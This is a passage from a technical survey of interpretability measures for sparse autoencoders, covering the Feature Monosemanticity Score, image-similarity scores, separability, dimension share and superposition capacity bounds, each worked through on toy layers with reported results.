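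## Scores that combine capacity and isolation

Feature capacity alone can't distinguish SINGLE from COPIES. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *Feature Monosemanticity Score* (FMS), which measures a feature's capacity and isolation together. It is high if one feature predicts the concept well, no other single feature does nearly as well, and combining features improves the prediction only slightly.

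### How the score works

The score uses decision trees, which classify an input by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. At each step, the training algorithm picks the feature and threshold that split the examples into the least mixed groups. It measures mixing by *Gini impurity*, which for a yes/no concept is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that has the concept. The impurity is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a pure group.

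Starting from labelled examples, half of them with the concept, the procedure has three steps:

1. Train a tree on all the features. The accuracy of its first question, called the root, is accs₀. This is the feature capacity, provided that the least mixed split is also the most accurate one.
2. Record the tree's accuracy at depths 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to the depth n at which it is almost perfect. These values, accs_cum₁ to accs_cumₙ, measure concept capacity.
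3. Remove the root's feature, train a new tree and record the accuracy of its root. After p removals, this accuracy is accs_p.

The score for one concept is then:

FMS_local@p = 2 × (accs₀ − accs_p)

FMS_global = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (accs_cumᵢ − accs₀)

FMS@p = accs₀ × (FMS_local@p + FMS_global) / 2

The local score is 1 if the best feature is perfect and the rest are no better than chance. It resembles the Mutual Information Gap, which also compares the best feature with the second-best. The global score is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy over the root. For several concepts, Härle and colleagues average the FMS of each.

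These measurements differ from the accuracy and removal curves in earlier sections in two ways. A tree of depth i can use up to 2ⁱ − 1 features, because different branches can test different features. The local score compares single features, whereas the removal curve uses a probe on all the remaining features. In SUBTYPES, removing the hockey feature leaves features that are 90% accurate together, but the best of them is only 60% accurate alone. An appendix to the paper outlines a version for linear classifiers that retrains on all the remaining features. Taken literally, it would give SUBTYPES a local score of 2 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.6, so its results would not be comparable with those of the tree version.

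Härle and colleagues illustrate the score with a public sparse autoencoder for Llama 3 8B. Across three datasets, its best latent has an average accuracy of 0.75, and its local and global scores average 0.10 and 0.79. Applying the formula to these averages gives 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79) / 2 = 0.33, but the paper reports 0.34, apparently because it computes a score for each dataset (0.37, 0.42 and 0.24) and then averages them.

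### What the toy layers score

Härle and colleagues didn't score the toy layers, but their formulas give the following values with unlimited data and one feature removed. VOTES has 25 features and PARITY has two. Two details come from the example code on the *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* project page: the root's accuracy is the first value in the global average, and the tree stops growing at an accuracy of 0.999.

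| Layer | Best feature | Next best | Local | Global | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINGLE | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COPIES | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| MIXED PAIR | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| VOTES | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| No information | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| SUBTYPES | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| PARITY | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

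For SUBTYPES, the tree's accuracy rises from 0.6 to 1.0 in five steps. The gains over the root are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.2. The global score is therefore 0.8, and the FMS is 0.6 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.24.

The score separates SINGLE from COPIES, as intended. But a layer with no information about the concept scores 0.25, more than SUBTYPES and PARITY, which both determine the concept exactly. Adding features to the uninformative layer doesn't improve accuracy, so its global score is perfect. For the same reason, deleting information can raise the score. If we delete 24 of the 25 features in VOTES, there are no other features to add to the remaining one, and the FMS rises from 0.28 to 0.49 even though the layer's accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.70.

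The global score also can't be lower than accs₀, because accuracy can't exceed 1 and so the average gain can't exceed 1 − accs₀. If the best latent is 70% accurate, a global score of 0.76 is close to the minimum of 0.7.

Härle and colleagues considered the harmonic mean of the local and global scores, which is 0 whenever either score is 0. It would give a score of 0 to the uninformative layer, but also to every other toy layer except SINGLE. They chose the ordinary mean because they wanted to reward a layer that does well on only one score, and because the harmonic mean reacts strongly to small changes near zero.

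Despite its name, the FMS is closer to a measure of completeness than of disentanglement, because it doesn't directly test whether a feature stands for only one concept. If the earlier neuron that responds to both French text and chess notation is the only one that responds to either, it scores 1.0 for French on news articles without chess, and 1.0 for chess on English texts with and without chess notation. Its average is then perfect although it is polysemantic. The overlap would lower the score only if a dataset for one concept included the other among its negative examples.

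### Ordinary and guided autoencoders

Härle and colleagues used the score to compare an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a *guided* one (G-SAE), which reserves one latent for each labelled concept. Its training minimises the usual reconstruction error plus a second loss, which uses the labels to push each reserved latent towards 1 when its concept is present and towards 0 when the concept is absent.

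They trained both kinds on activations from Llama 3 8B, with 24,576 latents, up to 2,048 of which could be active at once. The concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style (original lines compared with modern versions) and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers.

| Concept | Autoencoder | Best latent | Local | Global | FMS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
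| Toxicity | Guided | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style | Guided | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Private information | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Private information | Guided | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Average | Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Average | Guided | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The ordinary autoencoder's average of 0.27 is barely above the 0.25 of a layer with no information, but its best latents were about 70% accurate, so they were informative. The components look most like those of VOTES, with many latents that each predict the concept moderately well. On average, it took 41 of the ordinary autoencoder's latents to match the accuracy of one guided latent. For some labels, including phone numbers and usernames, it took more than 750.

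The guided autoencoder's average of 0.52 is close to the 0.50 of COPIES. But its best latent captures the concept imperfectly and is partly isolated, whereas all ten features in COPIES capture it perfectly. A single FMS value therefore doesn't show how a concept is distributed, so researchers need to report the score's components too.

Guidance evidently added one strong latent for each concept without removing the weaker evidence in other latents. Subtracting half the local score from the best latent's accuracy gives the accuracy of the next-best latent. In the guided autoencoder, this is 0.71 for toxicity and about 0.72 for the other two datasets, roughly the same as the best latents in the ordinary autoencoder. Härle and colleagues found that the second-best toxicity latent responded only to swear words and similar terms, and that the third-best Shakespeare latent responded to words like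 "shall".

Much of the rise in the global score, from 0.76 to 0.90, comes from the root's higher accuracy, which leaves less room for further gains. For toxicity, the guided autoencoder's global score of 0.80 is only 0.02 above its minimum of 0.78, while the ordinary autoencoder's score of 0.74 is 0.05 above its minimum.

The comparison shows that labels help an autoencoder isolate a chosen concept, but the ordinary autoencoder was trained without them. Each guided latent takes a weighted sum of activations and applies a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because it has this form and is trained on labels, it is close to an ordinary linear probe. Its accuracy is therefore better evidence of how easily a probe can read the concept from Llama's activations than of whether autoencoders discover such concepts on their own.

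The ordinary autoencoder was also a weak baseline for toxicity. The public autoencoder in the worked example, trained without labels on 8.5 billion tokens of general text, scored 0.42 on toxicity, higher than the guided one's 0.37, but only 0.24 on private information. Further training with labels raised its scores to 0.33 on private information and about 0.50 on toxicity, so guidance still helped when the starting point was better.

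Guidance roughly doubled the FMS but improved steering only modestly. Härle and colleagues rated the steered text on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines control of the concept with the quality of the writing. For reducing toxicity, the guided autoencoder scored 0.98, the ordinary one 0.95, and Llama without steering 0.89. For Shakespearean style, the guided autoencoder scored 0.72 and the ordinary one 0.64.

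### Scores based on similar inputs

FMS needs labels, so it can evaluate only concepts that researchers have thought to label. An alternative starts with the feature and measures how similar the inputs that activate it are. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, do this for images with their *MonoSemanticity score* (MS). They rescale a feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, use a separate image model to measure the similarity of each pair of images, and average the similarities with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

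MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here aₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between images n and m, and both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose two parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to a photograph of a ruler. A latent with an activation of 1 on both parrots and 0 on the ruler has an MS of 0.9. If its activation on the ruler is 0.5, the MS falls to (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.5.

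This formula follows *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The equation in the original paper by Pach and colleagues divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight, which would give even a perfect latent a score near zero if it rarely fired. Pach and colleagues report scores up to 1.00, so they evidently used the weighted average they describe in words.

Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement by showing people the 16 images that most strongly activate each of two features and asking which set looked more focused on one thing. The majority of three answers agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was 55.7% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. This test covers only the strongest activations, but weaker ones can involve different subjects. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show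 a feature that activated most strongly on polar bears and ice, and more weakly on subjects that included sports and food.

Pach and colleagues found much higher scores for autoencoder latents than for the original neurons of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. In each layer they tested, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent scored between 0.57 and 1.00. The highest scores came from the widest autoencoders, which have the most latents to choose from. But even in an autoencoder as wide as the original layer, about 90% of latents scored higher than the neurons.

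Sparsity alone can produce much of this difference. If a feature is active on nearly every image, its score is close to the average similarity of all images, whatever its high and low values mean. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect with a similar score for satellite images. A feature that is equally active everywhere would score 0.262. For one satellite model, the original coordinates averaged 0.265 and the latents of trained autoencoders 0.463 to 0.472. But the latents of an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder averaged 0.437, so they achieved 83% to 87% of the trained autoencoders' gain over 0.262. For a second satellite model, the share was 64% to 66%. Training raised the average, but comparing trained autoencoders only with the original coordinates would greatly overstate its contribution.

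The score also ignores how much of a concept a feature covers. A latent that fires on only a tenth of parrot photographs can score as high as one that fires on all of them. The hockey feature in SUBTYPES would probably score well because pictures of hockey players look alike, even though its low recall for "athlete" gives it a low FMS.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the score as a training target. Comparing every pair of images was too slow for this, so they rewrote the numerator as ½(‖Σ aₙhₙ‖² − Σ aₙ²), where hₙ is the similarity model's vector for image n, scaled to length 1. This gives the same result in a single pass through the images. For 65,536 images, it cut the computation from 1,516 seconds to 1.2. Training with the score raised the average MS of one CLIP autoencoder from 0.361 to 0.514 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. A higher MS is weak evidence when the model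 was trained to increase it, so a separate measure based on labels is more informative. That measure, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class, also rose in every combination they tested, in one case from 0.152 to 0.723.

Another weakness of MS is that it depends on the model used to measure similarity. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average similarity between images was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. The same autoencoder's MS was also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3, so switching similarity models could look like a change in monosemanticity.

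The *Tversky Monosemanticity Score* (TMS) needs neither labels nor a separate judge. A latent counts as active for an image when its activation is above its average in the training data. The latent's score is the average similarity between sampled pairs of images that activate it, where similarity is the number of latents active for both images divided by the number active for either. If one image activates latents for wings, beak and feathers, and another activates latents for wings, beak and sky, they share two of four latents, so their similarity is 0.5.

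TMS and MS ranked latents similarly for autoencoders trained on DINOv3, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. To test whether the scores predict the effect of deleting latents, Filus and Pokuciński removed the latents that a probe weighted most heavily for an image class and measured the loss of accuracy on that class. With one latent removed, the correlation between an autoencoder's average score and this loss was 0.78 for TMS and 0.72 for MS with CLIP, but MS had the higher correlation with the other two models. Each of these correlations covers 18 autoencoders that differ in sparsity and width, and either property could affect both the score and the loss.

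TMS scores a latent by comparing which latents are active across the images that activate it, so duplicate latents can distort the score. Suppose a polysemantic latent responds to parrots and rulers. A parrot image activates this latent and two others, and a ruler image activates it and two different ones. The images share one latent out of five, so their similarity is 0.2. If the autoencoder contains ten copies of the polysemantic latent, the images share 10 latents out of 14 and their similarity is 0.71. The latent then seems more coherent even though it responds to the same images. TMS may also give a misleadingly low score to a latent that responds only to the colour red, because red things appear in many different settings.

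### Scores based on separable activations

A neuron that responds to several concepts might still tell them apart by how strongly it responds. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic. They estimate the distribution of its activations for each of k concepts and measure how distinct the distributions are:

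D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the entropy of an equal mixture of the distributions minus the average of their individual entropies. When the concepts are equally common, it is also the mutual information between the concept and the activation. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The score for a layer is the average over its neurons.

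On five text datasets, the layer scores for Gemma-2-2B ranged from 0.308 to 0.405 for the original coordinates and from 0.446 to 0.709 for an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents. On news articles about world affairs, sport, business and science, the autoencoder raised the score from 0.366 to 0.709.

However, a layer can have high separability even when its features thoroughly mix concepts. Suppose we apply the score to MIXED PAIR with four equally common classes: French questions, French statements, other questions and other statements. The feature A + B is 2 for the first class, 0 for the next two and −2 for the last. The mixed distribution has an entropy of 1.5 bits and each class has an entropy of 0, so D = √(1.5/2) = 0.87. The other feature has the same score. A layer that separates the concepts, with one pure feature for French and one for questions, scores only √(1/2) = 0.71, because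 each pure feature divides the four classes into just two groups.

Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether separability helps in removing a concept without harming others. One method weakens an activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept. This method was more selective with autoencoder latents than with the original coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting the relevant features to zero was more selective with latents in only 19 of 40. These results suggest that the latents were easier to divide by activation strength, but that they were not each dedicated to a single concept.

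Another problem with layer averages is that they give every latent the same weight. An autoencoder can have a high average score even when the latents that contribute most to its description of a text are the hardest to interpret. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared latents by *dominance*, the share that one latent contributes to the total activation on an input. Across hundreds of autoencoders with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically contributed 7.8% of the total. The most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest.

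### Evidence for monosemanticity or its definition

These scores disagree partly because they measure different properties under one name. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, argues that most such properties don't define monosemanticity at all. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers use five criteria for calling a unit monosemantic: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a concept, it has a short description, it plays a single causal role in the model's computation, or nobody can split it into smaller parts.
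2. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another.
3. The criteria play different roles. Some provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, some describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand, and some say what monosemanticity is.
4. Only two conditions belong to the definition. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

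If the premises are right, a high FMS, MS, TMS or separability score can support the claim that a unit is monosemantic but can't establish it.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The hockey feature fires on a coherent set of inputs but detects few athletes. The features of MIXED PAIR have separable activations but mix two concepts evenly.

The fourth premise is more contentious because it makes a unit's meaning depend on what the network does with it. Suppose that in COPIES, later layers use only the first of the ten features. All ten have identical activations, so no score computed from activations can distinguish them. Under the fourth premise, however, the first could be monosemantic while the other nine are not. This fits the aim of explaining how a network computes its output, since the unused copies don't affect it.

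Input-based scores can also wrongly count a unit as polysemantic when the inputs that activate it look unrelated. The unit might have one precise role in a computation that makes sense only together with other units. The essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes a contrary "monosemanticity assumption" behind much work on autoencoders, that each unit stands for something people can interpret in isolation.

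The best reply uses a different definition, from Zhang and Wang, who define monosemanticity as a relation between units and a fixed list of concepts, at a stated level of detail, in which no unit stands for more than one concept. When researchers know the true relation, they can check this directly rather than rely on indirect evidence. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) does something similar for small networks with known inputs. It divides a neuron's strongest response to any one concept by the sum of its responses to all of them. For example, a neuron with responses of 3 and 1 scores 0.75. The paper generally calls a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, a threshold it describes as arbitrary. Zhang and Wang's definition doesn't depend on whether the network uses the unit, so the ignored copies in COPIES are also monosemantic.

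Defenders of this view can add that causal criteria also involve subjective choices. The essay *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* asks what the boundaries of "truthfulness" are when a researcher claims that part of a model causes it to be truthful. The ICML paper's definition also refers to a chosen level of detail, so researchers who choose different levels could reach different conclusions about the same unit.

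The reply works for toy models and other cases where the list of concepts is known, but it doesn't turn the current scores into definitions for language models. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model or of the units that carry them. They therefore treat automated descriptions of latents as evidence that depends on the texts, the level of detail and the model used to judge the descriptions. So both sides can treat existing scores for language models as evidence.

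They still differ on units that the network ignores, and how much this matters depends on the purpose. A developer who monitors text for toxicity can use an ignored copy if it detects toxicity accurately, but one who wants to make the model less toxic by changing a latent needs a latent that affects the output.

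## Capacity as a share of the available dimensions

In the previous sections, capacity meant how accurately features predict a concept. In research on superposition, it usually means how much of a layer's space a concept takes up. A layer of 512 neurons has 512 dimensions. If it stores 2,000 concepts, their directions must overlap, and each concept gets at most about a quarter of a dimension on average. The fraction of a dimension that a concept gets is its *dimension share*.

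Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it for a layer that represents each concept i by a direction w_i, which is what the concept adds to the activations when it is present at strength 1:

C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

The dot product w_i·w_j measures how much two directions overlap, and the sum covers all concepts, including i itself. A concept has a share of 1 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 0 if the layer does not represent it.

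Suppose three directions of length 1 lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the other two, so its share is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. The three shares sum to 2, the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the sum cannot exceed the number of dimensions, though it can be lower. For example, two directions 60 degrees apart in a plane have shares of 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6.

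If the concepts' strengths are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, a concept's share is also the fraction of the variance in its reading that comes from the concept itself. The simplest way to read a concept is to take the dot product of the activations with the concept's direction. For the first of the three concepts, this gives x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃, where the x's are the concepts' strengths. This reading has a variance of 1.5, of which 1 comes from x₁, so the share is 2/3.

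Rotating the axes leaves every dot product unchanged, so the share doesn't depend on the basis. In MIXED PAIR, A lies along (1, 1) and B along (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so each concept has a full dimension, even though the layer's disentanglement is 0. The concept in COPIES also takes up exactly one dimension, although ten features carry it.

### When concepts share a dimension

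Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a limited number of dimensions among concepts. The marginal return is the reduction in the network's loss per small increase in a concept's share. When the loss is as low as possible, moving share from one concept to another can't reduce it, so all concepts with partial shares have the same marginal return. A concept gets a full dimension if its return is still above this level at a share of 1, and nothing if its return is below this level at a share of 0.

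Concepts share dimensions only if returns diminish as a concept's share grows. If returns increase instead, each concept gets a full dimension or none.

In the small model that Scherlis and colleagues analyse, the outcome depends on how rare the concepts are. The model has to compute Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of concept i, with fewer neurons than there are concepts. Its average loss is:

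(k − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)²

The first term penalises giving a concept the wrong weight, and the second penalises overlap. The strengths have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and k is their kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴. If a concept is present in a fraction p of inputs, with strengths spread evenly around 0, then k = 1.8/p. The penalty for neglecting a concept therefore grows relative to the penalty for overlap as concepts become rarer.

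Suppose two concepts with importances of 1 and 0.5 could share one dimension, and each is present in 10% of inputs. The best shares are 0.71 and 0.29, with a loss of 1.73, compared with 4.25 if the first concept has the dimension to itself. If both concepts are always present, the first should get the whole dimension. In this model, sharing never reduces the loss when each concept is present in 60% or more of inputs. When each is present in 10% of inputs, the second should get no share if its importance is below about 0.12.

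### Toy models of superposition

Elhage and colleagues had already introduced an equivalent formula, which they called "feature dimensionality". They defined it for a network that compresses n concept strengths, x, into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is less than n, and then rebuilds the strengths as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The loss is the squared error, weighted by each concept's importance. Each concept is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a strength between 0 and 1.

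"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon, which gives each concept 2/5 of a dimension if the pentagon is regular.

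The opposite pairs show why rarity helps. If two concepts point in opposite directions along one dimension, the network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and rebuilds them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only the first is present, at a strength of 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which are correct. When both are present, at strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong.

If two concepts are each present independently with probability p, storing them in opposite directions gives an expected squared error of p²/3. Storing only the first and always guessing the average for the second gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1, these errors are about 0.003 and 0.031. For equally important concepts, storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7. Without the ReLU, the network can't filter out interference, so it gains nothing by storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

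Elhage and colleagues also stored up to 400 equally important concepts in 30 dimensions. As the concepts became rarer, their shares clustered at values such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. These clusters may be specific to this network, because shares changed smoothly in the model that Scherlis and colleagues studied. When concepts form small groups, with each group at right angles to the others, the axes can be chosen so that each neuron mixes only a few concepts, which makes the neurons easier to interpret. In Scherlis and colleagues' model, all the concepts that share dimensions form one large group, so neurons mix many of them.

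Correlations between concepts also affect the arrangement. The networks tended to put concepts that never occur together in opposite directions, and concepts that always occur together at right angles. When dimensions were limited, they sometimes merged two correlated concepts into a single direction. A network with too few dimensions for the five sports in SUBTYPES might store them in overlapping directions, since no athlete in that layer plays two sports.

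### Estimating superposition in real networks

Researchers can't calculate dimension shares directly for a real network because the formula requires the direction of every concept the layer stores, including those nobody has identified. Leaving out any overlapping concept makes the share look too large. For example, if we knew only two of the three directions in the triangle, we would calculate a share of 1 / (1 + ¼) = 0.8 instead of 0.67. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear which of their results apply to real networks.

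Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use sparse autoencoder latents in place of the unknown concepts. They estimate one number for the whole layer rather than a share for each concept. If p_i is latent i's fraction of the total activation across all latents and inputs, the *effective number of features* is

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

and the degree of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of neurons. Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one latent accounts for 70% of the activation and the other three for 10% each, F is 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues interpret any value above 1 as superposition.

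They tested the method on 100 toy networks that each represented 20 concepts with five neurons. The autoencoders' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' known weights. In another test, on a network with 64 neurons, F levelled off as the autoencoder grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing as the autoencoder split features into smaller and smaller pieces.

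They also compressed networks that reverse or sort short sequences. Below about 12 dimensions for reversing and 10 for sorting, compressing the layer reduced F and eventually ruined performance, but ψ did not rise above 1. This is consistent with the toy models, because these tasks probably need most of their concepts on every input.

F is less reliable as an absolute count because it gives little weight to rarely active latents. Suppose a layer stores 100 independent concepts, and one accounts for half the total activation while the other 99 split the rest equally. F is then 19.9. If the layer has 20 neurons, ψ is just below 1, which suggests no superposition, even though 100 directions can't all be at right angles in 20 dimensions. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure mainly to compare networks analysed in the same way. Their paper also gives two values of F for the same layer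 of Pythia-70M, 5,600 and 10,000.

They used such comparisons to study *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to these changes, which implies that adversarial training should reduce it. In Bereska and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended on the task and the network's size. For image classifiers with two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes.

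The researchers suggest that networks with spare capacity add features as a defense, while networks without it drop some. There were exceptions, such as two-class networks that sometimes had fewer effective features than three-class ones. The results are evidence that superposition doesn't always decrease, but they don't establish whether it causes vulnerability.

### How many concepts a layer can hold

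A layer that stores more concepts than it has dimensions can work only if few of them are present at once. If all three concepts in the triangle are present at equal strength, their directions cancel, and the activations are the same as when none is present. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as the three directions. A dark red and a salmon pink then have the same activations, but colours that contain at most two of the three components all have different activations.

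Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many neurons a layer needs to store m concepts when at most k are present at once. They assume the activations are the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If a linear probe must read every concept to within a fixed error, a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons.

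The proof that k² log m neurons are enough for m concepts, with at most k present at once, uses random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k concepts can shift the reading for another concept by at most ε. Random directions in a large space rarely overlap much, so a layer can hold a huge number of them. By the proof's formula, about 23,000 neurons are enough for a million concepts if at most ten are present at once and the error must stay below 0.5. With an error that small, a threshold of 0.5 classifies every input correctly when concepts are either on or off. The formula gives about four times as many neurons if 20 concepts can be present at once, but only about twice as many if the total number of concepts is squared.

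For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues prove that if a layer is too small, at least one probe overlaps by more than ε/k with at least 2k other concepts. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input that contains those k concepts shifts the probe's reading by more than ε. Adding a constant and an activation function such as ReLU to the probe doesn't avoid this problem.

These bounds cover every combination of k concepts. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied a ReLU readout that has to identify exactly which on/off concepts are present. If the n concepts have suitable directions in a layer with d neurons, the readout almost always succeeds with random combinations of up to roughly d/log n concepts. The limit falls to roughly √d if the readout must succeed with every combination.

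In one of the researchers' examples, 25 neurons represent 50 concepts, and the directions for any two concepts overlap by 1/7 or −1/7. With three concepts present, interference can raise the reading for an absent concept to at most 3/7 and lower the reading for a present one to at least 5/7, so a threshold between those values always separates the two. With four present, both readings can be 4/7, so no threshold is guaranteed to separate them. Even so, the readout identified all six concepts in one combination that the researchers show.

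The results show that suitable directions exist, but not that training finds them or that real concepts combine by simple addition. A layer can store far more concepts than the next layer can read at once because, as Garg and colleagues point out, each neuron in the next layer acts as only one linear probe.

### A small share and an accurate probe

The dimension share is based on reading a concept along its own direction, but a probe can use a different one. Two concepts along (1, 0) and (½, √3/2), which are 60 degrees apart, each have a share of 0.8. A probe with weights of 1 and −1/√3 gives 1 for the first concept and 0 for the second, so it reads the first without interference from the second. Scherlis and colleagues also consider another definition of the share, which gives both concepts a full dimension here.

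When a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions, some interference is unavoidable, but a probe can still be accurate. In the layer with 23,000 neurons and a million concepts, each concept's share averages at most 0.023 of a dimension. Even so, a linear probe can detect any of the concepts without error as long as no more than ten are present.

The share is small because each concept is rare. If every input contains ten concepts chosen at random, a given concept is present in one input in 100,000. When it is present, the probe's reading is close to 1. On all other inputs, the reading consists only of interference, typically about 0.02. The interference is far too small to cross a threshold of 0.5, but it occurs on every input and so accounts for about 98% of the reading's variance.

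A single neuron in this layer is much less informative. Each concept raises or lowers every neuron by the same small amount, so the other concepts in an input easily mask its effect. Suppose half the examples in a dataset contain a particular concept, and every example also contains nine other concepts chosen at random. The best threshold on one neuron detects that concept with about 62% accuracy. A probe on all the neurons is 100% accurate, even though the concept has only about 2% of a dimension.

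## How the choice of basis changes the answer

A linear probe on a whole layer can use any direction, so rotating the axes doesn't change its accuracy. A threshold on one feature can only use the axes as they are. In MIXED PAIR, the features are f₁ = A + B and f₂ = A − B, where A is "is French", B is "is a question", and each is +1 or −1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new features:

g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 = √2·A

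g₂ = (f₂ − f₁)/√2 = −√2·B

| Measure | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for A, best single feature | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy for A after removing that feature | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Completeness | 0 | 1 |
| Disentanglement | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy for A, linear probe on both features | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mutual information between the layer and A, in bits | 1 | 1 |
| Dimension share of A | 1 | 1 |

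A is distributed over two features on the original axes and localised in one on the rotated axes, although only our description of the layer has changed.

Rotation can also spread concepts out. Suppose a layer has 1,024 features, each equal to a different concept coded +1 or −1, and the concepts are balanced and independent. We can rotate the axes so that every new feature is a sum of all 1,024 concepts, each weighted by 1/32 or −1/32. The best threshold on any new feature then predicts any one concept with only about 51% accuracy, while a linear probe on the whole layer still has 100% accuracy.

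A linear probe applies a threshold along one direction, and we can always rotate the basis to make that direction an axis. If we choose the basis to suit one concept, feature capacity therefore equals the accuracy of the best linear probe, and every concept that a linear probe can read perfectly is localised. Whether a concept is localised is interesting only if we choose the basis for some other reason, or if one basis localises many concepts at once.

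### Reasons to prefer one basis

The choice of basis matters partly because the nonlinearity gives a layer a privileged basis. If ReLU acts on the original features of MIXED PAIR, it turns both (−2, 0) and (0, −2) into (0, 0), so non-French questions can no longer be distinguished from other non-French texts. If it acts on the rotated features instead, all four kinds of text stay distinct.

We could also prefer the axes on which the fewest features are active at a time, which is roughly what a sparse autoencoder is trained to find. In MIXED PAIR, this favours the original axes, which mix the two concepts, because one of the original features is always 0 while both rotated features are always nonzero. The absolute values add up to 2 on the original axes and 2.83 on the rotated ones. A sparse autoencoder with four latents could therefore lower its sparsity penalty by learning "French question",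 "French statement", "other question" and "other statement" rather than the two concepts separately.

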